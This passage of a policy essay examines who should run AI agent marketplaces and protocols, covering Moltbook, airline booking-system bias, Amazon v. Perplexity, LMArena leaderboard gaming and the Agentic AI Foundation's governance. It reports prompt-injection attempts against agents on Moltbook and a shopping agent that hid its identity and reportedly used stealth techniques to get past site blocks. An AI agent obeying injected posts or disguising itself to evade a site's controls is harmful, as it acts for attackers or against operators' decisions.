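A single owner is also easier to hold responsible. The buyer with the unwanted servers knows which company to complain to, and that company can change a bad rule the same day. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) want to weaken platform companies but grant that central control makes users comparatively easy to govern. They also accept that these companies' data, computing power, engineers and security practices may make their agents more convenient than the alternatives.

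The remaining argument is that competition between venues deters owners from favouring their own agents. Suppose a marketplace handles $100 million of trade a year and takes 5%, or $5 million. Steering buyers towards the owner's agent would bring in another $1 million. If a tenth of the trade leaves as a result, the owner loses $500,000 in commission and still profits from steering. If more than a fifth leaves, steering loses money. So competition can deter steering without a regulator, provided that enough customers notice the steering and have another venue to use. It is doubtful that they would notice, given that people in Project Deal rated their deals as equally fair whichever model had bargained for them.

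Rinehart (2026) makes a similar argument about rules in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. By early 2026 companies were trying three approaches to shopping agents. eBay banned them. Shopify required a human to review each purchase and directed developers to its own checkout technology. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were writing protocols for dealings between agents and merchants. Rinehart advises governments not to endorse any one protocol, because nobody knows which will prove most robust and the winner may be a hybrid. A capable agent might also translate between several protocols and choose one for each purchase.

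MCP's history since then supports this, because its developers could not have dropped stored sessions so easily in July 2026 if a regulator had written the old design into law. But the argument is stronger for protocols than for venues. An agent can easily learn five message formats, but it can't move a supplier's three years of customer reviews from one marketplace to another, and translating messages won't help if a shop refuses to serve it.

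### Moltbook and its sale to Meta

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site where agents post, comment and vote while their owners watch. Many agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that operates on the user's own computer and can read files and connect to messaging apps, so a hostile post could do damage well beyond the site. Researchers at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway counted 506 injection attempts in the first 72 hours. An injection attempt is text written to make any agent that reads it follow the poster's commands.

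The site was also insecure. The security company Wiz found that outsiders could read its database, including login tokens for about 1.5 million agents, and anyone with a token could post as that agent. Wiz also found that only about 17,000 people were behind those 1.5 million accounts. The operator has since fixed the flaws, according to the Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). A committee would probably have launched later and checked more, but a sole owner could make the repairs without anyone's consent.

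On 10 March, six weeks after the launch, Meta said it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed sum. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the team went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division meant to speed up the company's model development. The month before, OpenAI had hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, the software behind many of the agents on the site.

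A sale like this can change a venue even if its rules stay the same. The new owner can see how agents built on rivals' models behave, including which tricks fool them, and may be able to use that record to improve its own. It also has a reason to favour some participants, which the old owner did not. Meta's reason grew stronger in September 2026, when it launched its shopping assistant, Muse. None of this is evidence that Meta has favoured its own agents on Moltbook. But agent owners who were happy with Schlicht as operator had no say in who took over, and a venue that is neutral only because its owner has no stake in the participants can lose that neutrality when it is sold.

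Leaving a discussion site is easy, since the user only has to tell the agent to stop posting. A supplier that gets half its orders through a marketplace would find it much harder to leave, as small airlines learned in the 1980s.

### Sabre and Apollo

American Airlines built Sabre with IBM in the early 1960s to keep track of its own seats. United had a similar system called Apollo. In 1976 both airlines began putting terminals in travel agencies, where one screen could show the flights of many airlines. This saved the agencies many phone calls, and rival airlines wanted to be listed because the agencies sold so many of their tickets. American and United now ran a market in which they also sold tickets.

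Each owner wrote the formula that decided the order of flights on the screen. In a 1982 study, American found that travel agents chose the flight on the first line more than half the time and a flight on the first screen 92% of the time, even though they could page down to see more. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of position, since a sensible formula puts good flights first, but they explain why the owners cared so much about the formula.

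At first American only adjusted the weight of factors such as journey time and connections. It later went further, according to Thomas Petzinger's *Hard Landing* (1995), a history of the US airline business. When New York Air began competing with American between LaGuardia and Detroit in late 1981, its flights soon dropped to the bottom of Sabre's screen. Bookings dwindled, and New York Air went from eight Detroit flights a day to none. American also withheld Continental's discount fares from Sabre on 49 routes where the two competed.

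Robert Crandall, American's president, defended preferential display before Congress in 1983, saying that it and the market share it brought were the competitive reason for having created the system at all. This is a candid version of the investment argument. If bias pays for the venue, a ban on bias may mean that nobody builds the next one.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned the bias in 1984. Owners could no longer use an airline's identity to order the flights, and they had to apply the same ranking criteria and fee schedule to every airline. The systems survived and stayed profitable, so the ban did not ruin the airlines' existing investment. The episode doesn't show whether they would have made that investment under such a rule, because American had built Sabre for its own use well before the system displayed rivals' flights.

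The rules also left the owners some advantages. Agencies that used Sabre kept booking American more often than other agencies did, which the industry called the halo effect. Every airline was charged the same fee, but this burdened rivals more because an owner paid the fee to itself. In 1988 the Department of Transportation, which had taken over the rules, found the fees well above cost. Owners could also give their own flights faster and more reliable booking functions, which the department addressed when it revised the rules in 1992, eight years after they were introduced.

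The department let most of the rules lapse on 31 January 2004 and the ban on biased displays six months later. American, United and the other big US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems by then, and travellers could compare fares online. Over twenty years, the change of ownership and new competition had removed much of the reason for the rules.

An AI marketplace would be harder to police than Sabre in one respect, because it can give each buyer's agent a different list, and no person might ever look at it. Any travel agent could see the order of flights on a Sabre screen, and a rival airline could ask a friendly agency to print it out.

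### Amazon v. Perplexity

The airline systems listed their owners' rivals because travel agencies wanted a full timetable. Amazon, by contrast, has tried to keep other companies' shopping agents out of its store. It has blocked crawlers from Google, Meta and the AI company Perplexity, and Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon had extended the block to the agent ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. The dispute that went to court is over Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has an optional assistant that can shop for its user.

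*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser works. The browser runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for something from Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity chose not to include a user-agent string, a line of text that would have shown Amazon when the assistant was active and let Amazon block it.

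Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Amazon said Perplexity itself enters the store, because its servers direct the assistant. The complaint, which Chaffer quotes in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, also accused Comet of passing itself off as Google Chrome, exposing customers to attack and generating false ad views that Amazon had to pay to filter out.

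Perplexity answered that its computers never touched Amazon's. In its view, the assistant is software with no intent, much like a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Perplexity also told the court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). FindLaw reports that Amazon disputed this and said it feared a worse shopping experience for its customers.

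Both accounts could be true. Amazon does have competing products. Its Buy for Me agent, introduced in April 2025, buys goods from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app, and Alexa for Shopping followed in May 2026. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that Amazon doesn't tell users how its agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives. But the complaint about disguise also has support from outside the lawsuit. Chaffer notes that Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, had separately documented Perplexity using "stealth" techniques to get past blocks.

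The district court sided with Amazon in March 2026, after calling the matter close, and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out. The appeals court suspended the order before it took effect and threw it out on 4 August. Smith reasoned that the statute punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and that on the facts before the court, the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

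The ruling is narrow. It leaves open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws or on other facts, and under a footnote Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked all the court's judges to reconsider. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

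Amazon then turned from hacking law to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal because the judges had relied on a record in which Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

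The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta refused a request to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant can't see passwords or payment methods.

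At present, an owner in Amazon's position can block an agent it detects and can ban agents in its contract with customers, but it can't rely on the hacking statute on facts like these. Enforcing the contract has awkward consequences. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, who might now face claims themselves. If every site set its own terms for agents, people could break contracts without knowing it. But Goldman accepts that sites need some power to refuse traffic, since they use it against real attacks.

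Amazon defends its position by comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair if the agent imposes costs on the shop or misrepresents its prices. It is weaker if the agent does only what customers could have done themselves, because a restaurant that refuses delivery apps will normally still serve a customer who sends a friend to collect dinner.

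The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas have proposed a middle position, which Rinehart summarises and criticises. Users would have a right to deploy an agent if it worked through their own browser and login, acted only at their direction, identified itself as an AI agent for a particular user and collected no more data than the purchase required. Without the user-agent string, Comet would fail the identification condition. Rinehart objects that an agent differs from a human shopper because someone can copy it and run thousands at once, and that shops would have to rebuild their systems before any settled standard exists. Rate limits would answer part of the first objection, and the second is mostly about when to introduce the right.

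The proposal needs to combine identification with a right of access. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so without a right of access its developer has a reason to hide it. But if agents had that right and could not be identified, a shop could not tell a customer's assistant from a fraudster's. Chaffer suggests that the user's delegation should determine whom an agent acts for, while the platform's permission determines where it may act. The platform would still have the power to refuse agents, which is what the two companies are fighting over.

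### Is an owner without its own models safer?

Amazon and the airlines competed in the markets they ran, so an obvious remedy is to give venues to owners that don't. LMArena is a good test of this remedy because it has no competing model of its own. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it became a company in 2025. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing which models they were. The site turns millions of these votes into a ranking that developers cite when they launch a model.

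*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that LMArena's ranking favoured a few large developers. It found that LMArena let some companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 versions were equally good, their scores would differ by chance. With a typical measurement error of 10 points, the highest score would be expected to be about 20 points above that version's true level.

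Fresh votes after release would correct for luck, but private testing also lets a developer pick the version that voters like most. Meta went further and submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which reached second place in April 2025. When LMArena added the version that Meta had released, it came 32nd.

Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests, while 83 models with openly available weights together received about 30%. To measure the data's effect, they trained a small model on different mixtures. Increasing the share of this data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, without a matching gain on a test of general knowledge. A developer with more of the data could therefore improve its ranking without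 building a generally better model.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models LMArena ranks, so they had a stake too. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on pre-release testing in March 2024, that any developer could do such testing, and that a company that chooses to submit fewer versions has not been treated unfairly. It disputed the paper's simulation and some of its figures on open models. It also rejected the proposal to publish every private score, arguing that the public can't use unreleased models.

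The reply is partly convincing, because the rules were equal and anyone could enter many versions. But a company that can afford to train 27 versions benefits much more from that rule than one that can afford two. Publishing the number of private attempts would have let readers discount the winning score without exposing any unreleased model.

After the Maverick episode, LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it revised its policies to require fair and reproducible submissions. It also responded to criticism of unequal sampling by agreeing to work on a new method for choosing which models appear in contests. These changes followed public embarrassment and outside research, and the research was possible only because LMArena had released some of its data.

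A company that owns no model has none of its own to favour, but it still depends on its participants. LMArena needs the best-known models because they attract the visitors whose votes make its ranking worth citing. It raised $100 million from investors in May 2025 and that September began selling evaluation services, whose likely customers include the companies it ranks. Only large developers can hurt such an operator by leaving. This kind of owner is probably safer than a rival developer, but its rules may favour its biggest participants even if nobody intends it.

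Google owns Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and launched the Kaggle Game Arena there in August 2025 as a place for models to play games against each other. Two of the eight models in its first event, a chess knockout, were Google's. OpenAI's o3 won, beating xAI's Grok 4 four games to none in the final, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came third.

The owner's stake mattered less here because chess leaves little to judge. Anyone with a chess program can replay the moves and confirm who won, and Kaggle published the code that connected the models to the board. Google still chose the game, the entrants, the instructions and the number of retries after an illegal move. The retry limit mattered because Moonshot's Kimi K2 lost all its games to o3 by repeatedly failing to produce legal moves, and a more generous limit could have made the match closer. One exhibition that the owner didn't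 win is weak evidence of fairness, but the published code and moves are better evidence than LMArena's voters could provide. A procurement marketplace falls between the chess exhibition and LMArena, because outsiders can check whether a delivery arrived but can't as easily check whether the buyer's agent saw the best offer.

### Agents that answer to their users

Kapoor and colleagues suggest that if owners can't be made neutral, users could have agents strong enough to resist them. They distinguish a platform agent, which a platform company controls and uses to serve its own interests, from an agent advocate, which represents only its user. An advocate would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, so that neither its developer nor the venue could watch what it did.

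Such an agent could compare offers across several venues, visit a site without handing over the user's browsing history, and move the user's business elsewhere if an owner began to cheat. If agents made it easy to notice steering and to leave, the owner of the marketplace with $5 million in commission could gain less from cheating before a fifth of the trade left. Two agents that had already met could also deal directly and avoid the owner's commission.

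The proposal depends heavily on outside support. Kapoor and colleagues want capable models that platform companies don't control, and public computing power to run them, because a company could withdraw its model from an agent that threatened its business. They want competition authorities to stop platforms from blocking agents. They also call for open protocols, credentials that tie an agent to a responsible person or company, and clearinghouses to secure transactions and provide recourse.

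Neither Comet nor Muse meets the definition of an advocate, because Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and Muse belongs to one of the largest platform companies. Amazon's disputes over them are contests between companies to be the intermediary between shoppers and shops. A victory for Perplexity would help both advocates and platform agents gain access to shops.

Loyalty is also hard to guarantee. Kapoor and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to keep an agent faithful to its user, and that a company that starts out selling advocates may later find it more profitable to sell its users' attention. To address the second danger, Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a legal duty of loyalty to users for companies that build or deploy consumer agents, starting with fields such as health and finance. These companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users to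 their own products against the users' interests, use data only for the task unless the user agrees otherwise, and ask before certain high-stakes actions. A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, would have agent providers register with the Federal Trade Commission and would forbid some self-serving conduct.

A duty of this kind covers only a company whose own agent acts for the user. It would bind Amazon as the provider of Alexa for Shopping, but not as the owner of a store that another company's agent visits. The owner could still rank its own goods first or answer the visiting agent slowly. A loyal agent might detect some of this, but in the shopping tests described earlier, even a strong model did not look past the first page of a large steered catalogue.

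Kapoor and colleagues accept that advocates would still need some matchmaking service, and that advocates alone would not prevent collusion or failures that spread from agent to agent. They doubt that the new clearinghouses would turn into platforms, because each would perform only one of the many functions a platform bundles. The airline systems are a reason for caution, since Sabre did little more for travel agencies than list and book flights, and that was enough to empty New York Air's planes to Detroit.

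## Can rival developers run a venue together?

American and United could bias their screens because each owned one. If all the airlines had jointly owned a single screen, none could easily have put its own flights first. Competing companies sometimes share control this way through a consortium, an organisation they fund and govern together.

The closest thing AI developers have built to a jointly run venue is the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, A2A and several other pieces of shared software. It governs protocols and doesn't run a marketplace, so it can't turn away a seller, rank offers or suspend anyone. But its projects' decisions affect every venue that uses the protocols. If A2A required agents to recheck their spending limits before each commitment, the server purchase would have ended differently on any marketplace that followed the rule. If the Agent Card required a field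 that only one company's identity service could fill, that company's rivals would be hurt everywhere, even on marketplaces with honest owners. The foundation is also the best available evidence of how rival developers share power when they set up a joint body.

### How the Agentic AI Foundation works

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software, announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. It is a "directed fund", in which members pay into a common budget and their own board decides how to spend it. Its first projects were MCP, from Anthropic; AGENTS.md, a format for telling coding agents about a project, from OpenAI; and goose, a program for running agents, from the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The foundation had more than 250 members by the time A2A joined in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a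 new home* (2026).

The founders call it neutral mainly because no single company controls it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) points out that A2A's 150 or so partner organisations include direct competitors and argues that they would not stay together under a protocol that one of them owned. A company that builds on a rival's protocol has to worry that the rival will change it to suit its own products. Developers can also use the protocols without joining or paying.

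Rivals have worked together there. In January 2026 MCP gained its first official extension, MCP Apps, which OpenAI and Anthropic developed jointly. It lets a tool show charts and forms inside a conversation. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, credits the neutral home for making the collaboration possible. Nalley chairs the foundation's board and works for Amazon Web Services. The credit may be too generous, because OpenAI had adopted MCP in March 2025, while Anthropic still owned it. But using a rival's protocol is a smaller commitment than helping to write it.

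Neutrality requires more than freedom from control by one company. A body run by eight companies could treat those eight alike and still favour them over everyone else.

### Seats and vetoes

A company's influence in the Agentic AI Foundation depends on the membership it buys. Platinum membership is listed at $350,000 and includes a seat on the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews proposed projects. The charter allows only eight platinum members, and the same eight have held the places since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold membership costs $200,000, and gold members share one elected seat. Silver members pay $5,000 to $75,000, depending on how many employees they have, and have no seat. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as associates, without a vote.

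*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares these terms with those of two older Linux Foundation funds. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) looks after Kubernetes, which manages programs spread over many computers, and the PyTorch Foundation looks after a widely used machine-learning library.

| Board seats | Agentic AI Foundation | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
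| Platinum | One each, with a limit of eight members | One each, no limit | One each, no limit |
| Gold | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | Two chairs of technical bodies and two elected programmers | One associate and one technical representative |
| Platinum share with the Agentic AI Foundation's members of February 2026 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 18 | 8 of 25 |

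The last row applies each foundation's formula to the same membership. The lists in Agentic AI Foundation (2026) and its founding announcement add up to 8 platinum, 36 gold and 102 silver members in February 2026. Under either of the older formulas, the platinum members would have lost their majority. The comparison is a little unfair, because without a limit more companies would probably have bought platinum seats. Even so, at list prices the 36 gold members would together pay $7.2 million for one seat, while the platinum members would pay $2.8 million for eight.

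Some of the companies with little influence compete with those on the board. Mistral AI, a French model developer, is a silver member. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was also a silver member at the launch. Huawei shares the gold seat with dozens of other members. Consumer Reports, which tests products for shoppers, joined as an associate, so it has no vote on how shopping agents will communicate.

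The technical committee, which examines new projects, consists of one member from each platinum company. Anyone can watch recordings of its meetings. Members of every tier can join the working groups, which cover subjects such as identity and "agentic commerce", and the Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* tells newcomers that priorities are actually set in these groups. A silver member with good engineers may therefore have more influence than the allocation of seats suggests, as long as the platinum members do not object to the result.

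Another rule concentrates power within the eight. During a three-year start-up period, any platinum member that contributed a project can veto changes to the charter, new rules or policies, a higher limit on platinum members, and the admission of more projects. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this veto, and found no such period in the other two foundations. If Mistral wanted a platinum seat and seven of the eight companies were willing to make room, OpenAI or Anthropic could still refuse alone. The veto would last until about December 2028 if the period runs from the launch.

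Google wrote A2A, but it probably did not gain a veto when the protocol joined the new foundation in August 2026. Google had donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, before the new foundation existed, so it no longer had the protocol to contribute. Axios describes the 2026 step as a move out of the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio. Bucknall and colleagues consulted the charter in October 2026 and still listed only the three original companies. Google could argue that it was the contributor in substance, since its engineers started the protocol.

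### MCP's lead maintainers

The board leaves the protocols to each project's technical leaders. Anthropic announced in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* that MCP's governance would not change. Under MCP's rules, two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers, who vote on changes to the protocol. MCP's contributor guide describes the lead role as "held for life". Programmers call this arrangement a "benevolent dictator for life", and it is fairly common in open-source software.

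Both lead maintainers of MCP work at Anthropic. David Soria Parra helped create the protocol there, and Den Delimarsky, who previously worked at Microsoft, became a lead maintainer in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Of the six other core maintainers, two work at Anthropic and one each at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Only a lead maintainer can propose a change to these rules. Two-thirds of the core maintainers must then approve it, and so must the Linux Foundation company that holds the project. If the leads, who belong to the core group, also vote, a change needs six votes out of eight. Four of the eight people work for Anthropic, so a change would need votes from at least two Anthropic employees and at least two of the others. A lead can also remove a core maintainer, which makes the two-thirds rule a weaker check on the leads than it appears.

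In *Model Context Protocol Governance*, Soria Parra (2025) explains that positions belong to individuals rather than companies to prevent capture by any single organisation. In a later proposal, *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, Soria Parra (2025) rejected elections for new leads as slow and disruptive, and argued that letting every maintainer propose amendments would make the rules unstable. The proposal is dated 5 December 2025, four days before Anthropic announced the donation.

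Tying a position to a person somewhat limits the employer's control over it. Anthropic can't give Soria Parra's position to a more obedient employee, and a lead who left for Google would keep the position. But the leads still depend on their employer for pay and promotion, and when one leaves the position, the other picks the successor.

A2A spread control more evenly from the time it joined the Linux Foundation. Its 2025 rules gave eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, one seat each on its steering committee. That prevented Google from deciding alone but again gave the votes to a few large companies.

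### Is the concentration of power a problem?

Bucknall and colleagues object more to the combination of these rules than to any one of them. They also found that, when they checked, the same people held several positions. A lead maintainer of MCP chaired the foundation's technical committee, a core maintainer was its co-chair, and another core maintainer sat on both the committee and the board. In Kubernetes, by contrast, active contributors elect a steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch has a lead maintainer much like MCP's, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

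They also found no conflict-of-interest policy in the foundation's charter. CNCF's charter lists neutrality as a value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions. It also gives companies that only use the software their own advisory body. For agent protocols, such a body could represent the merchants and buyers affected by the results.

The paper warns that MCP's leads could steer the protocol towards their employer's models, or block a feature that would help a competitor, and nobody outside could remove them. It does not claim that any abuse has occurred. MCP has some safeguards. The leads are expected to explain their decisions publicly, and a core maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group must not share an employer with either side. But no similar rule prevents a lead from vetoing a proposal that would hurt Anthropic.

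A security dispute illustrates the decisions at stake. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits could pass a command from a settings file straight to the user's operating system, so an attacker who could alter the file could run any program. One proposed fix would have let MCP launch only verified tools. Anthropic replied that the design assumes trustworthy settings, so the makers of each application must protect them. This left the work to other companies, but the fix would have broken the way every existing local server starts. An elected committee might well have made the same choice, but the companies that had to do the work would have found it easier to accept if they'd had a vote.

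Defenders of the arrangement can reply that a fast-growing project needs a few people who can decide quickly and keep the design coherent. The history of network standards gives this some support. In the 1980s, national delegations spent years negotiating a set of standards called OSI, which governments and large manufacturers backed. OSI lost to TCP/IP, the internet's protocols, whose engineers tested working programs as they went. Concentrated control may also help with security, as Bucknall and colleagues admit, because leaders can impose a fix that a committee would delay.

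The engineers behind TCP/IP won without leaders appointed for life, and the internet's standards body now uses a lottery to pick the people who choose its leaders. PyTorch shows that a project can have a strong leader and still be able to remove them. The need for speed may justify a start-up period, but it doesn't explain why MCP's lead roles have no end date.

Another reply is that anyone unhappy with MCP can copy its code and start a competing version. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that this would work, because the companies that might back a competitor already support MCP through the foundation. The threat to leave is probably credible only from large companies. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon left together, their customers might follow, so MCP's leaders have good reason to listen to them. A small company that left would lose access to thousands of tools and have little effect on anyone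 else.

### The projects of October 2026 and Interoperable Context

In October 2026 the foundation accepted four more projects, two of them from companies without a platinum seat. *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that Anthropic contributed Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions that an agent can load when needed, and OpenAI contributed Open Responses, a common way for applications to send requests to different companies' models. Hugging Face contributed OpenEnv, for training environments, and the Chinese company Alibaba contributed OpenSandbox, for running agents' code in isolation.

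The veto did not keep out projects from smaller members or from China. Neither Hugging Face nor Alibaba gains a veto, though, since only platinum members can have one. OpenAI based Open Responses on the interface it already used for its own models, so if the format becomes standard, other developers will have to adapt more than OpenAI will. This advantage is a normal reward for sharing useful work, but it gives companies a reason to compete over whose project the foundation accepts.

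Some members are also working outside the foundation. In December 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Notion announced a group called Interoperable Context. They want people who switch AI systems to be able to take their documents, instructions and skills with them, and they promise to support shared formats and develop new ones where none exist. Anthropic, Google and Amazon are not listed as participants, although the group says in its letter that it wants to build on standards including Anthropic's MCP and Agent Skills. The group has invited other companies to join, so their absence in the first days may not mean that they refused.

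The group's promise is also narrower than its name suggests. The letter lets companies keep conversation histories and memories private. Losing these is much of what makes a familiar assistant hard to leave, and easy switching was one of the few pressures on venue owners that did not need a regulator. A coalition of developers is less likely to agree on a format that helps customers leave its members than on formats that help all of them.

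### How members have misused joint bodies

Two American court cases show how a company can turn a joint standards body against a competitor, and they point to opposite weaknesses.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a few well-placed people were enough to turn a standards body against a competitor. The society (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers that nearly every state had made part of its law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel sold a competing device with a short time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code.

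He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, and together they planned a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off could have a time delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply himself. The reply went out on ASME's letterhead and implied that devices with a delay were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

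The Supreme Court held ASME liable, although the society had gained nothing and its leadership had not approved the scheme. The officers had acted with ASME's apparent authority, and the Court reasoned that liability would encourage the society to prevent such abuse. The case also weakens the argument that individual membership prevents capture, since ASME's committees consisted of individual volunteers too. An agent protocol could have the same problem. If a working-group chair said in an e-mail that a rival's agent did not comply, a marketplace might remove the rival. A sensible rule would bar anyone with a competing product from drafting such answers, and would require every answer to be published with its writers' names.

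*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) involved a vote that was open to almost anyone. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt. The code approved steel pipes for electrical wiring, and Indian Head proposed adding the plastic pipes it made. An expert panel agreed, so the proposal went to the association's members at their 1980 annual meeting.

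Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. They spent more than $100,000 on memberships and attendance. Allied's recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board found that the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them, and let the result stand. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law automatically triples. The Supreme Court rejected Allied's defence that it had only been lobbying for a code that governments would adopt.

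Nobody could pack the Agentic AI Foundation's board like this, because all but one of its seats belong to eight named companies. But if the eight share an interest, as the steel companies did, they can control the board without recruiting anyone. If the board were opened up using the PyTorch Foundation's formula and the Agentic AI Foundation's prices, three friendly companies could add a seat by buying gold memberships for a total of $600,000, a small sum for a large developer. CNCF's formula reduces this risk by never giving gold members more than three seats. A joint marketplace could also count companies with the same owner as one member and make new members wait some months before they vote.

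### When a joint body has to admit outsiders

A joint venue could harm competitors just by leaving them out. The leading American case on this is *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912). Twenty-four railways met at St. Louis, where trains had to cross the Mississippi River. An association that came to include 14 of them bought the bridges, the main ferry and the rail terminals, so that no train could practically pass through the city without using them. Other railways could join only if all the existing members agreed.

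The Supreme Court saw benefits in a single shared terminal and told the association's members to reorganise rather than break up at once. They had to let any railway become a joint owner on fair terms, and let railways that preferred not to join use the facilities on terms as close as possible to the owners' own. The court would order dissolution only if the members failed to agree on such a plan.

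The ruling distinguishes using a venue from controlling it, and the Agentic AI Foundation does much better on use. Anyone may build on MCP or A2A without permission, so companies outside the limit of eight can still use the protocols even though they can't sit on the board. A joint marketplace would be different, because a seller has to be admitted before it can trade. If eight developers owned a marketplace that handled most agent purchases and refused any ninth owner, it would look a lot like the arrangement in St. Louis. It would still matter whether sellers could trade elsewhere, and starting a new marketplace, though hard, is easier than building another bridge over the Mississippi.

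American law is stricter when a group of companies shuts out a rival than when a single company does. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court was reluctant to make a company share its facilities with rivals. It said the railway case was different because several companies had acted together, and a court could simply order them to admit the outsider on equal terms. A seller shut out of a jointly owned marketplace may therefore have a better claim than one shut out of Amazon's. This gives companies that fear exclusion a legal reason to favour joint ownership.

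A joint venue can still expel members. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative expelled a shop without a hearing. The US Supreme Court held that this was automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed to compete. An agent marketplace could therefore remove a seller that takes payments and delivers nothing, but it would need better reasons and fairer procedures as it grew.

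### What competition law lets rivals agree on

Competition law allows most of what a shared venue needs, though companies sometimes cite it as a reason not to cooperate at all. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the justification, chiefly agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. They usually judge joint standards by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

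Rival developers could normally agree lawfully on a message format, a way to prove who is responsible for an agent, a safety test, a cancellation period, a log retention period and a dispute procedure. They could not lawfully agree on what each charges for its own agents or which customers each will serve, or agree to refuse to deal with a low-priced newcomer. A safety test is lawful if it measures safety, but if the members chose the pass mark because only their own models could reach it, a court could treat the test as a way to exclude competitors.

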